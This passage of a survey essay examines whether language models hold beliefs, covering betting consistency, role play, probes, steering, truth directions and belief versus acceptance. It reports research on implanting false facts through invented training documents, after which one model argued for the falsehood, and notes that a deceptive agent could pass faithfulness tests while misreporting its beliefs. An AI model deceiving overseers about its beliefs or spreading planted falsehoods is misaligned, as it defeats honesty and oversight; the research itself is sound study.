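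Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on real forecasting questions. Someone who thinks an event is 30% likely should bet against it if the market price implies 45%. The models bet in line with their own probabilities at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet the other way. They had bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. Yet each model mostly kept betting in the same direction when the experimenters changed the payoff rule. An interpretationist could therefore treat the bets as the better guide to what the model believes and its stated probabilities as poor reports. Lewis, who counted speech as just one kind of behaviour, would have no objection in principle.

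When a model's behaviour doesn't fit the beliefs we attribute to it, the mismatch may sometimes come from its desires rather than its beliefs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models could often state how uncertain they were, but acted as if errors hardly mattered, even when the penalties were severe. We could say such a model doubts its answer but does not care about the penalty. But if we invent a new indifference every time a prediction fails, attributing beliefs no longer helps us predict anything.

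In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by making no assumption about a model's preferences. They reason that the probability a model states for a diagnosis should summarize everything it has inferred about the patient. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to a disease in each of a hundred patients, but in a separate conversation diagnoses it in only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to have the disease more often than the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

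All four models that Yamin and colleagues tested failed in this way on all four medical tasks. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6% for the other three. Their second test asked whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises, and only one of the sixteen combinations of model and task clearly failed it.

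These failures are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results. If a stated probability is a slightly random reading of a hidden degree of belief, a decision based on the same degree of belief will add some information beyond the stated probability. The failures show that the number a model gives is not exactly its degree of belief, but they don't show that the model has no degree of belief. Passing both tests would not prove much either, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sophisticated agent could pass them while deliberately misreporting what it believed.

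Language models can sometimes do better by departing from Bayes' theorem. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* that some ways of feeding evidence to a model led to nearly perfect Bayesian updates, while others led it to use rules of thumb, which often gave better results on the task. They infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate, so reasoning correctly from it can give worse results. People's judgments also violate the rules of probability, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models deviate from them in similar ways. Anyone who denies that models have beliefs only because they violate these rules would have to deny that people have beliefs too.

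Models do not always name the factor that seems to have decided their choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. From 400 such problems, they estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the models named the attribute that was decisive according to the weights only 61.0% of the time.

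Part of this gap comes from close calls, where two attributes mattered almost equally. But in 314 cases where the attribute identified by the weights differed from the one the model named, removing the first changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the second. The models therefore had stable priorities that they could only partly report. Freedman and Toni, borrowing from Schwitzgebel, call this "superficial belief" and stress that it is a weak form of belief. They have not shown that these priorities connect with anything else the models do.

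### Whether newer models are more coherent

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 (high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout |
| Freedman and Toni | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B, Ministral-3-14B |
| Smolin and Wilder | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 in three sizes |

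The oldest models gave the worst results, but the studies also used different methods. In the diabetes test, Pal and colleagues made the models answer with a single character, which left no room to reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities in problems with an exact solution, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer in problems with no exact solution.

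Recent models also rarely contradict themselves outright. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 questions, twenty times each. They chose clear questions with high stakes or obviously good answers, because a coherent agent may answer an ambiguous or trivial question differently each time. The models took the same position all twenty times on 71 to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues designed their method to catch only glaring contradictions, and do not claim it proves the models coherent.

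### Imitation and role play

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who have beliefs. A program that imitated people well enough would sound as if it had beliefs, whether or not it did. In 2026 Henry Shevlin distinguished three ways of regarding language models: as mindless machines, as role players and as minimal cognitive agents. The first two views are consistent with the models sounding as if they have beliefs.

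Those who see a mindless machine often say that it is only predicting the next token. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject this reasoning in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). A low-level description can be true of something that also has beliefs, just as a person's neurons only pass signals to one another. Cappelen and Dever prefer to start from what everyone can observe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

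1. ChatGPT answers questions, for example about the capital of France.
2. Answering questions in this way takes knowledge.
3. Whoever knows something believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

An advantage of the argument is that it doesn't depend on any theory of belief. But people also say that a device with a written list "answers" a question about the pills, and nobody concludes that the device knows where they are. If answering requires knowledge, a sceptic will say that ChatGPT only appears to answer. Cappelen and Dever insist that ChatGPT literally answers, which is much more plausible than saying the same of the device, because a model can deal with new questions. The argument then rests on that ability as well as on the word "answer".

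The imitation hypothesis also has to explain that ability. Nobody had written about whether a particular patient in Smolin and Wilder's cases had kidney disease, so the models had no text to copy. To give sixteen answers that fit together, a model has to extract much the same information from the profile each time and use it in different ways. An imitator that can do this has at least some of what functionalists require of a believer.

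Framing does not affect the strongest models' decisions, which is some further evidence against simple imitation. People often treat a bet differently from an equivalent decision, so a faithful imitator of people should do the same. But the models may have learned to write like a statistics textbook, which would still be imitating human text. Smolin and Wilder asked the models to reason before every answer, so a model could estimate a probability, work out the threshold and compare the two in writing. That would explain how it avoids framing effects, but not why its estimate for the same patient stays similar from one question to the next.

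In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues used the game of twenty questions to develop the idea of role play. A model says it has thought of an object, and the user asks yes-or-no questions to guess it. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Apparently the model had never settled on an object and was playing the part of someone who had. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) turns the game into an experiment and distinguishes contradictions between a model's answers from inconsistency in its unspoken choice.

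The example is a good reason to distrust models' reports about their own thoughts, but it is much weaker evidence about their other beliefs. If the object is a whale, the model still has to answer correctly that it is a mammal and lives in the sea. An actor who plays a doctor need not know any medicine, because somebody else wrote the lines. But if he kept giving good advice to new patients without a script, we would conclude that he knew some medicine.

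Interpretationists can account for pretence. Suppose a user tells a model that her pills are in the second drawer, then asks it to play a forgetful aunt who thinks they are in the kitchen. In character, the model says "in the kitchen". When the user ends the game and asks again, it says "in the second drawer". The best interpretation of the whole conversation is that the model believes the pills are in the drawer and was pretending when it said otherwise. This works only if some answers are more plausibly out of character than others. If every reply were equally part of some role, as Shanahan's account suggests, there would be characters with beliefs but no separate speaker playing them.

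### Which thing would hold the beliefs

Suppose the woman tells a model in one conversation that her pills are in the second drawer. Later she moves them to the top drawer and tells the model so in a new conversation. If she then asks in both conversations where the pills are, she gets two different answers. If the believer is the trained model, meaning the network that serves all its users, it seems to have contradictory beliefs. If each conversation is a separate believer, one of them has an outdated belief.

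In a 2025 manuscript, Chalmers considers what people are talking to when they talk to a language model, and leans towards something close to a single conversation. The physical computer is a poor candidate, since one machine may handle many conversations at once and one conversation may move between machines. Another candidate is the character the model adopts, such as a helpful assistant, which may be the same in millions of conversations. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026) approach the question through "persona vectors", patterns in a network's activations that are associated with particular character traits.

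Smolin and Wilder tested how much a single conversation affects a model's answers. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning, then sampled five answers to a question about the probability from each piece, or branch. The branch typically explained about half the variation in a model's answers about a case. If the reasoning made no difference, answers from the same branch would be no more alike than answers from different branches.

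They also used answers from one branch to predict other answers. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the evidence came from the same branch, but evidence from a different branch usually still helped. So two conversations with the same model start with much the same beliefs, which can diverge as the model reasons differently in each. The figure of one half does not measure how far the beliefs diverge, because it is a share of the total variation, which may be small.

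An interpretationist can attribute different beliefs to different believers. Facts the model learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, show up in nearly every conversation, so belief in them could be attributed to the model as a whole. Beliefs based on what a user tells the model about her pills, or on what it works out about a patient, are more naturally attributed to the conversation.

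We can attribute beliefs to the characters a language model plays only if those characters are stable. Graham and colleagues examined versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on narrow sets of examples. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when they asked it twenty times who it was. Another was trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, and other researchers had reported that it took on his character. It often claimed to be Hitler when asked "Who are you?", but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?", which a single character with Hitler's beliefs would not do.

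How much the evidence of incoherence proves depends on what we take the believer to be. Yamin and colleagues obtained each probability and each decision in separate conversations. If the conversation is the believer, a mismatch between them is a disagreement between two believers, not a contradiction in one. Filbry and colleagues therefore ask for related probabilities both in one conversation and in separate ones, and look for sets of bets that would lose money whatever happened. For example, a model that gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its not happening should be willing to pay 1.10 for two bets, one on each outcome, that together return exactly 1. If both probabilities come from the same conversation, they count against all the candidates for the believer. If they come from different conversations, they count mainly against the trained model and any character that is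 supposed to be the same in both.

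## Whether language models contain states that work as beliefs

Smolin and Wilder estimated a language model's degree of belief from its answers, without looking for anything inside the model that corresponded to it. Interpretationists would say they didn't need to. Functionalists and representationalists also want to know what state, if any, produced the answers, and what else that state does. Researchers can record every number a model's network computes and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain, but finding out what the numbers mean is hard.

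### How a probe works

The network starts with a list of numbers for each token and revises it in a series of layers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the main pathway, the "residual stream", as a running total. Each layer takes the total as input and adds its own output to it. Part of that output comes from components called attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The final total for the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

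A probe is a small, separate program that tries to read some property off these activations. Training and testing one for truth takes four steps:

1. Collect sentences that are clearly true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary".
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Adjust the probe until it sorts the recorded activations correctly into true and false.
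4. Test it on the activations for new sentences.

The probe receives only the model's activations, not the sentences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to scanning people's brains while they consider a claim and trying to tell from the scans alone whether they believe it. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add the results. If a linear probe works, the activations for true and false sentences differ along some direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call this a truth direction.

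A more complicated probe may learn to do the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. To rule this out, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares a probe for DeepSeek-R1 with an identical one trained on random labels. The first was right 87.98% of the time and the second 28.24%. A linear probe was right only 31.85% of the time on the same task, so the failure of a simple probe does not prove that the information is missing.

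The best-known early success involved the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board, and it learned to predict legal moves. Using probes, they could then determine from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Other researchers have used linear probes to recover the rough positions of cities from the activations of Llama 2, a model trained only on text.

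However, a probe's success does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the list of moves determines the board. Othello-GPT might therefore store only the moves, and a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the board from them. Even if Othello-GPT does store the board, it might choose its moves without using it. The stored board would then be like a photograph of the open drawer on a household robot's disk that none of the robot's programs ever used.

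### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change its activations and watch the output, a method called steering. If *v* is the list of activations at some layer and *d* is a direction that seems to carry the information, they replace *v* with *v* + *m*·*d*, where *m* sets the size and sign of the change. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explains that researchers commonly find *d* by recording activations for two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other.

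Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations so that, according to their probes, a square on the board had changed. The model's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced it. This is good evidence that the model uses the state the probes found, and the result is hard to explain if the model has only memorized games.

Steering can also change a model's output without changing anything the model reasons from. Pushing activations towards "false", for example, might only make the word "false" more likely. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test for this. The experimenters trained models to keep a written record of a state that changes according to known rules. Suppose the record is a running total of 5, and someone edits the activations to represent 7 but leaves the written 5 alone.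 A model that uses the edited state should write 10 if the next instruction is to add 3, and 14 if it is to double the total. A bias towards one answer could not produce both. The models did continue from the edited state in this way, but according to the paper, not every edit that changes behaviour works like this.

There are other reasons to be cautious about experiments that edit a model's activations. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) treats adding a direction and removing it as separate tests. Adding it shows that a state can affect the output, while removing it shows whether the output normally depends on that state. An edit may even activate a pathway the model does not normally use. Damaging a network also changes its behaviour, so *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) interprets an effect only if the model still answers "True" or "False" as instructed.

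Sometimes a probe works but steering does not. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the audience's level of expertise from a model's activations, but pushing the activations along the corresponding direction did not change what the model wrote. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the experimenters may have changed the wrong layer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) still concludes that combining reading and steering is a stronger test than using either alone.

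### Four conditions on a belief-like state

Showing that a model uses a state does not show that the state is a belief. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a special case, because it is clear what the model should do with it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for beliefs in general, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the claims researchers decode from the state should mostly be true on questions the model ought to be able to answer. Interpretationists such as Davidson also start by assuming that a speaker is right about obvious things. Herrmann and Levinstein add that true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. A state that only marked familiar sentences would fail this test, because "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is familiar but false. A person brought up on lies might fail it too while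 still having beliefs, so accuracy seems to be a sign of belief rather than part of what belief is. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the decoded claims be reasonable given the model's training, but this is much harder to test.

A state meets the condition of *coherence* if its true-or-false labels are logically consistent, extend to combinations such as "P and Q", and stay the same when the wording of a sentence changes. A state that labeled both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true would fail. The condition comes from decision theory, which requires degrees of belief to obey the rules of probability, and from Davidson and Lewis. Coherence alone is weak evidence of belief, because a state that recorded what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could also be perfectly coherent.

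*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work for every subject. A model that marked truths about cities along one direction and truths about numbers along an unrelated one would fail this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt it mainly for practical reasons, since a probe is most useful on questions nobody has answered yet. They accept that it goes against the spirit of theories that do not require inner representations. It best suits Fodor's representationalism, because he held that all beliefs share one format. But Moore and Botterill describe a taxi driver who has a mental map of the streets. He may store other facts as sentences, and nobody would deny that he has beliefs about both the streets and those other facts.

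The last condition, *use*, requires the model to tend to rely on the state in producing text as a believer relies on a belief. Everyday psychology and decision theory both treat beliefs as guides to action, and functionalists would insist on something like this condition. The model's representation of the audience's expertise fails it if the model doesn't use that representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If someone shifts the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should recommend the newspaper instead.

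It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation as a belief than whether it uses one for grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are" as the next word. The expected effect of changing a belief depends on the model's other beliefs and its aims. True beliefs would help a deceptive model as well as an honest one, but the two would write quite different things. Chisholm and Geach raised this difficulty for behaviourists, and looking inside the model does not remove it.

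### Truth directions

The first truth probes were each trained to meet a single condition. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy, and these did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none of the sentences contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025), accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues had trained probes for coherence instead, and these also failed on negated sentences.

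Later work suggests an explanation. According to Bürger and colleagues, models track truth along two directions. One is general, and the other reverses for negated sentences. If we give each direction a value of +1 or −1, four sentences look like this:

| Sentence | General direction | Direction that reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | −1 | −2 |
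| Paris is not in Spain. | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on the first two sentences could use either direction or their sum, since all three separate true from false perfectly on those sentences. On the negated sentences, a probe that used the sum would do no better than chance, and one that used only the second direction would get them all wrong.

Training on both kinds of sentence lets a probe find the general direction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that judged new statements with 94% accuracy from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. In later layers the information was either lost or no longer easy to separate. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore have represented the right one in an earlier layer. But information that fades before the output might not have influenced it, so it becomes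 more important to test whether the model uses the information.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on individual attention heads.

| Condition | What they found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models were strongly sensitive to truth. |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. |
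| Coherence | Moderate across the models. |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. |

They measured coherence by testing probes on different datasets and by using calibrated probes. A calibrated probe gives probabilities that match how often it is right, so researchers can check, for example, whether the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one.

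The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had already reported that probes on head outputs consistently did better than probes on whole layers. This may be because the residual stream mixes everything the model has computed, while one head contributes only a small part of it.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories of belief, such as minimal functionalism. A state that carries information about truth and affects behaviour has part of a belief's role. The moderate result for coherence matters more for fuller versions of functionalism, such as Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's, which require beliefs to combine in inference. If a model marks each of two sentences as true but not what follows from them, its states have only some of the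 effects of beliefs. But people also miss consequences of what they believe, so the question is how much coherence to require.

Truth directions somewhat resemble Schiffer's belief box. In both, the same content can be present with or without the mark that makes the system treat it as true. But no set of test sentences can establish that the mark stands for exactly truth. Researchers have to use settled facts, and almost all of these are also easy to check online and accepted by scientists, so a probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would pass the same tests.

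*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested whether the mark affects behavior outside true-or-false questions. It reports that a model retracts a wrong answer only when its activations mark that answer as incorrect, and that steering this mark changes whether the model retracts. The model was also more likely to check an answer when its activations marked it as incorrect. A state that leads a system to check and withdraw its answers functions more like doubt than one that only affects whether it says "True" or "False".

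### Facts implanted by training

A truth probe reads a state that exists only while the model processes a sentence. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's lasting representations are in its weights, which normally stay fixed after training. Researchers can study these representations by changing the weights so that the model treats something false as true, and then seeing how far the change spreads.

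In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts varied in how much they conflicted with what the model had learned.

| Kind of falsehood | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |
| Conceivable earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. |
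| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Glaring error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

They compared three methods. The first asserted the falsehood in a carefully written prompt, without changing the weights. The second edited the weights directly so that the network associated a particular subject with something new. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the falsehood as true, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

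One falsehood was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would use it, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. None of these tasks states the temperature, but the answer to each depends on it. Both the prompt and the invented documents led the model to apply the falsehoods in such tasks, though less so for the glaring errors. Direct editing often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact and left the rest unchanged.

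The experimenters then told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the falsehood, and had a second model argue with it for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the falsehood. The model trained on documents usually kept it unless it was glaring, and even tried to persuade the second model of it. Probes gave similar results. In the model trained on documents, the implanted claims often resembled genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world remained distinguishable. In the prompted model, representations of the claims differed from those of things it had really learned.

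These tests cover much of what dispositionalists and functionalists ask of a belief. The implanted fact affected reasoning several steps away, guided action and survived objections. Direct editing, which changes one association, is the closest thing to replacing one stored sentence, and it worked worst. That result fits Ramsey, Stich and Garon's suspicion that networks don't store beliefs separately, but it doesn't prove it, because better editing tools might work better.

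The model trained on the false law of gravity was an in-between case. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly said the law was false. Schwitzgebel would describe this model the way he describes Ben, who has read that the bridge is closed but drives towards it anyway. A representationalist might say the model had stored two conflicting claims, and that the task determined which one it used.

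### Choosing between two answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues studied shorter-lived states that arise while a model reasons. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions paired with false claims about the answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" with the claim that it was New York, and let the models reason before answering.

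To measure how strongly each answer figured in the model's processing, they took a set of activations from the reasoning and put them in place of the "x" in a prompt like "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted "Paris" as present in those activations. They repeated this across many layers and positions, and subtracted the share of activations in which the false answer was present from the share for the true one. A positive score therefore means that the true answer dominated. The medians for the factual questions were as follows:

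| What the model read with the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral sentence mentioning the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, attributed to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
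| The false answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The scores moved in sensible directions, and models usually gave the dominant answer. To test whether dominance caused the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the losing answer by adding its activations back in during the reasoning. This succeeded in 66.7 to 85.4% of factual questions, depending on the model and which answer they strengthened. They counted any shift in the intended direction as a success, even if the final answer stayed the same. Chance alone would therefore give about 50%, so the effect is real but smaller than the percentages suggest.

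The measure also tracks which answer a model represents strongly, which is not quite a belief in the ordinary sense. "Paris" by itself is neither true nor false, and a model can represent New York strongly while reasoning that the claim about New York is wrong. Averaging over the whole course of the reasoning reduces this problem, as does the control with a neutral sentence, which lowered the scores much less than asserting the false answer did. Concluding that the model accepts the answer as true still takes a further step.

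### How far a network is from a stored table

Some sceptics say that language models only memorize text and repeat it with small changes. If so, the models' inner workings would be closer to those of Block's lookup-table machine than to those of a believer. Goldstein and Levinstein respond by citing a network that changed from one kind of processing to the other during training.

Nanda and colleagues trained this network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. At first the network answered all the sums in its training data correctly but did badly on new ones, as we would expect if it had memorized a table. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new sums too. The researchers examined the network and found that it had learned to place numbers on a circle and add them as angles. On a clock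 face, nine is at 270 degrees and five is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Once the network could add this way, training removed the parts that had stored the memorized answers.

The network's processing became entirely different, but its answers to the training sums stayed the same. An observer could have detected the change by trying new sums, but not from the training sums alone. This is a small, real example of the difference that Block's argument depends on, though nobody would attribute beliefs to either version of the network.

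Othello-GPT is a less clear case. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained a version of the model only on games that began with three of them. It predicted legal moves just as well in games that began with the fourth, so it was not just recalling games. But Lin and colleagues later found evidence that Othello-GPT gets from the board to its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles.

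A collection of thousands of rules differs from Block's lookup table in two ways. The rules start from a representation of the board that the network must compute from the moves, and the same rule can apply in a vast number of games, whereas each reply in Block's tree belongs to a single position. A functionalist can therefore accept that Othello-GPT has a state that represents a particular square as black, since that state has its own causes and affects many predictions. It is much less clear that the model represents the rules of Othello. It may follow them only as Dennett's chess program followed a policy of bringing its queen out early.

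Large language models probably combine memorized answers, narrow rules and general methods, so they may have states that work as beliefs about some topics but not others. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation found that it answered some questions by combining separately stored facts. Block's machine cannot do this, because it only looks up replies that its programmers worked out in advance.

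### Belief or mere acceptance

David Chalmers has proposed "propositional interpretability", a programme that aims to explain what AI systems do in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire, the way people explain one another. Probes and steering are among the obvious tools for this. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that these tools are not enough on their own, because they do not distinguish belief from other states that resemble it.

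Their main example is acceptance, a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman contrasted with belief in 1992. Accepting something means taking it for granted when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. Suppose the woman is about to run out of pills and thinks the chemist is probably open on Sunday. Since missing a dose would be serious, she plans as if it will be closed and goes on Saturday. If she only wanted shampoo, she would wait until Sunday. The stakes change what she accepts but not her belief about the chemist, which would change if she saw a notice with the opening hours.

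Acceptance could meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief. People mostly accept things that are true, keep what they accept reasonably consistent, do so on every subject and use it to decide what to do. To tell acceptance from belief, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see which affects the state. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes, as now used, can detect such a subtle difference. They add that an observer can understand people with fragmented beliefs only by watching them in several situations. They therefore recommend starting with the model's behaviour in many kinds of conversation, varying its instructions, its tools and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

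Goldstein and Levinstein consider the behavioural evidence about language models much more limited than the evidence about people, but say that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". They therefore expect the question to be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists. This is partly persuasive, because researchers can run a model on exactly the same input as often as they like, changing a single activation each time. But researchers can have access to every number without understanding what the numbers do, and Herrmann and Levinstein stress that nobody yet has a good overall account of how these models produce their text. The behavioural evidence has also become less limited, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves point to programs that plan and carry out long coding tasks.

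Behavioural and internal evidence are most useful together, as the experiments on implanted facts show. After reading falsehoods in a prompt, Llama applied them in many tasks, so its behaviour in those tasks looked like belief. But it dropped many of them when challenged, and a probe found that its representations of them differed from those of its genuine knowledge. We would expect roughly this from a system that had accepted a claim for the conversation without believing it. Each result gives some reason to think Llama had done so, and the case is stronger with both than with either alone.

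The same distinction casts doubt on the measure that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used. An encyclopedia is better evidence than an anonymous post, so a belief should respond to that difference. In Gemma, changing the source moved the score by 0.18. Changing the instruction from trusting its own knowledge to treating the user as authoritative moved it by 0.48, though such an instruction is hardly evidence about the capital of France. Llama's score also moved more with the instruction than with the source. The measure may therefore track what the model will go along with more than what it believes. But the instruction could also suggest that the user is reliable, which would be evidence, so a cleaner test would keep the evidence fixed and change only the consequences of being wrong. If a truth probe's reading then stayed the same while the model's decision changed, the probe would be tracking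 something more like the woman's opinion about the chemist than her plan.
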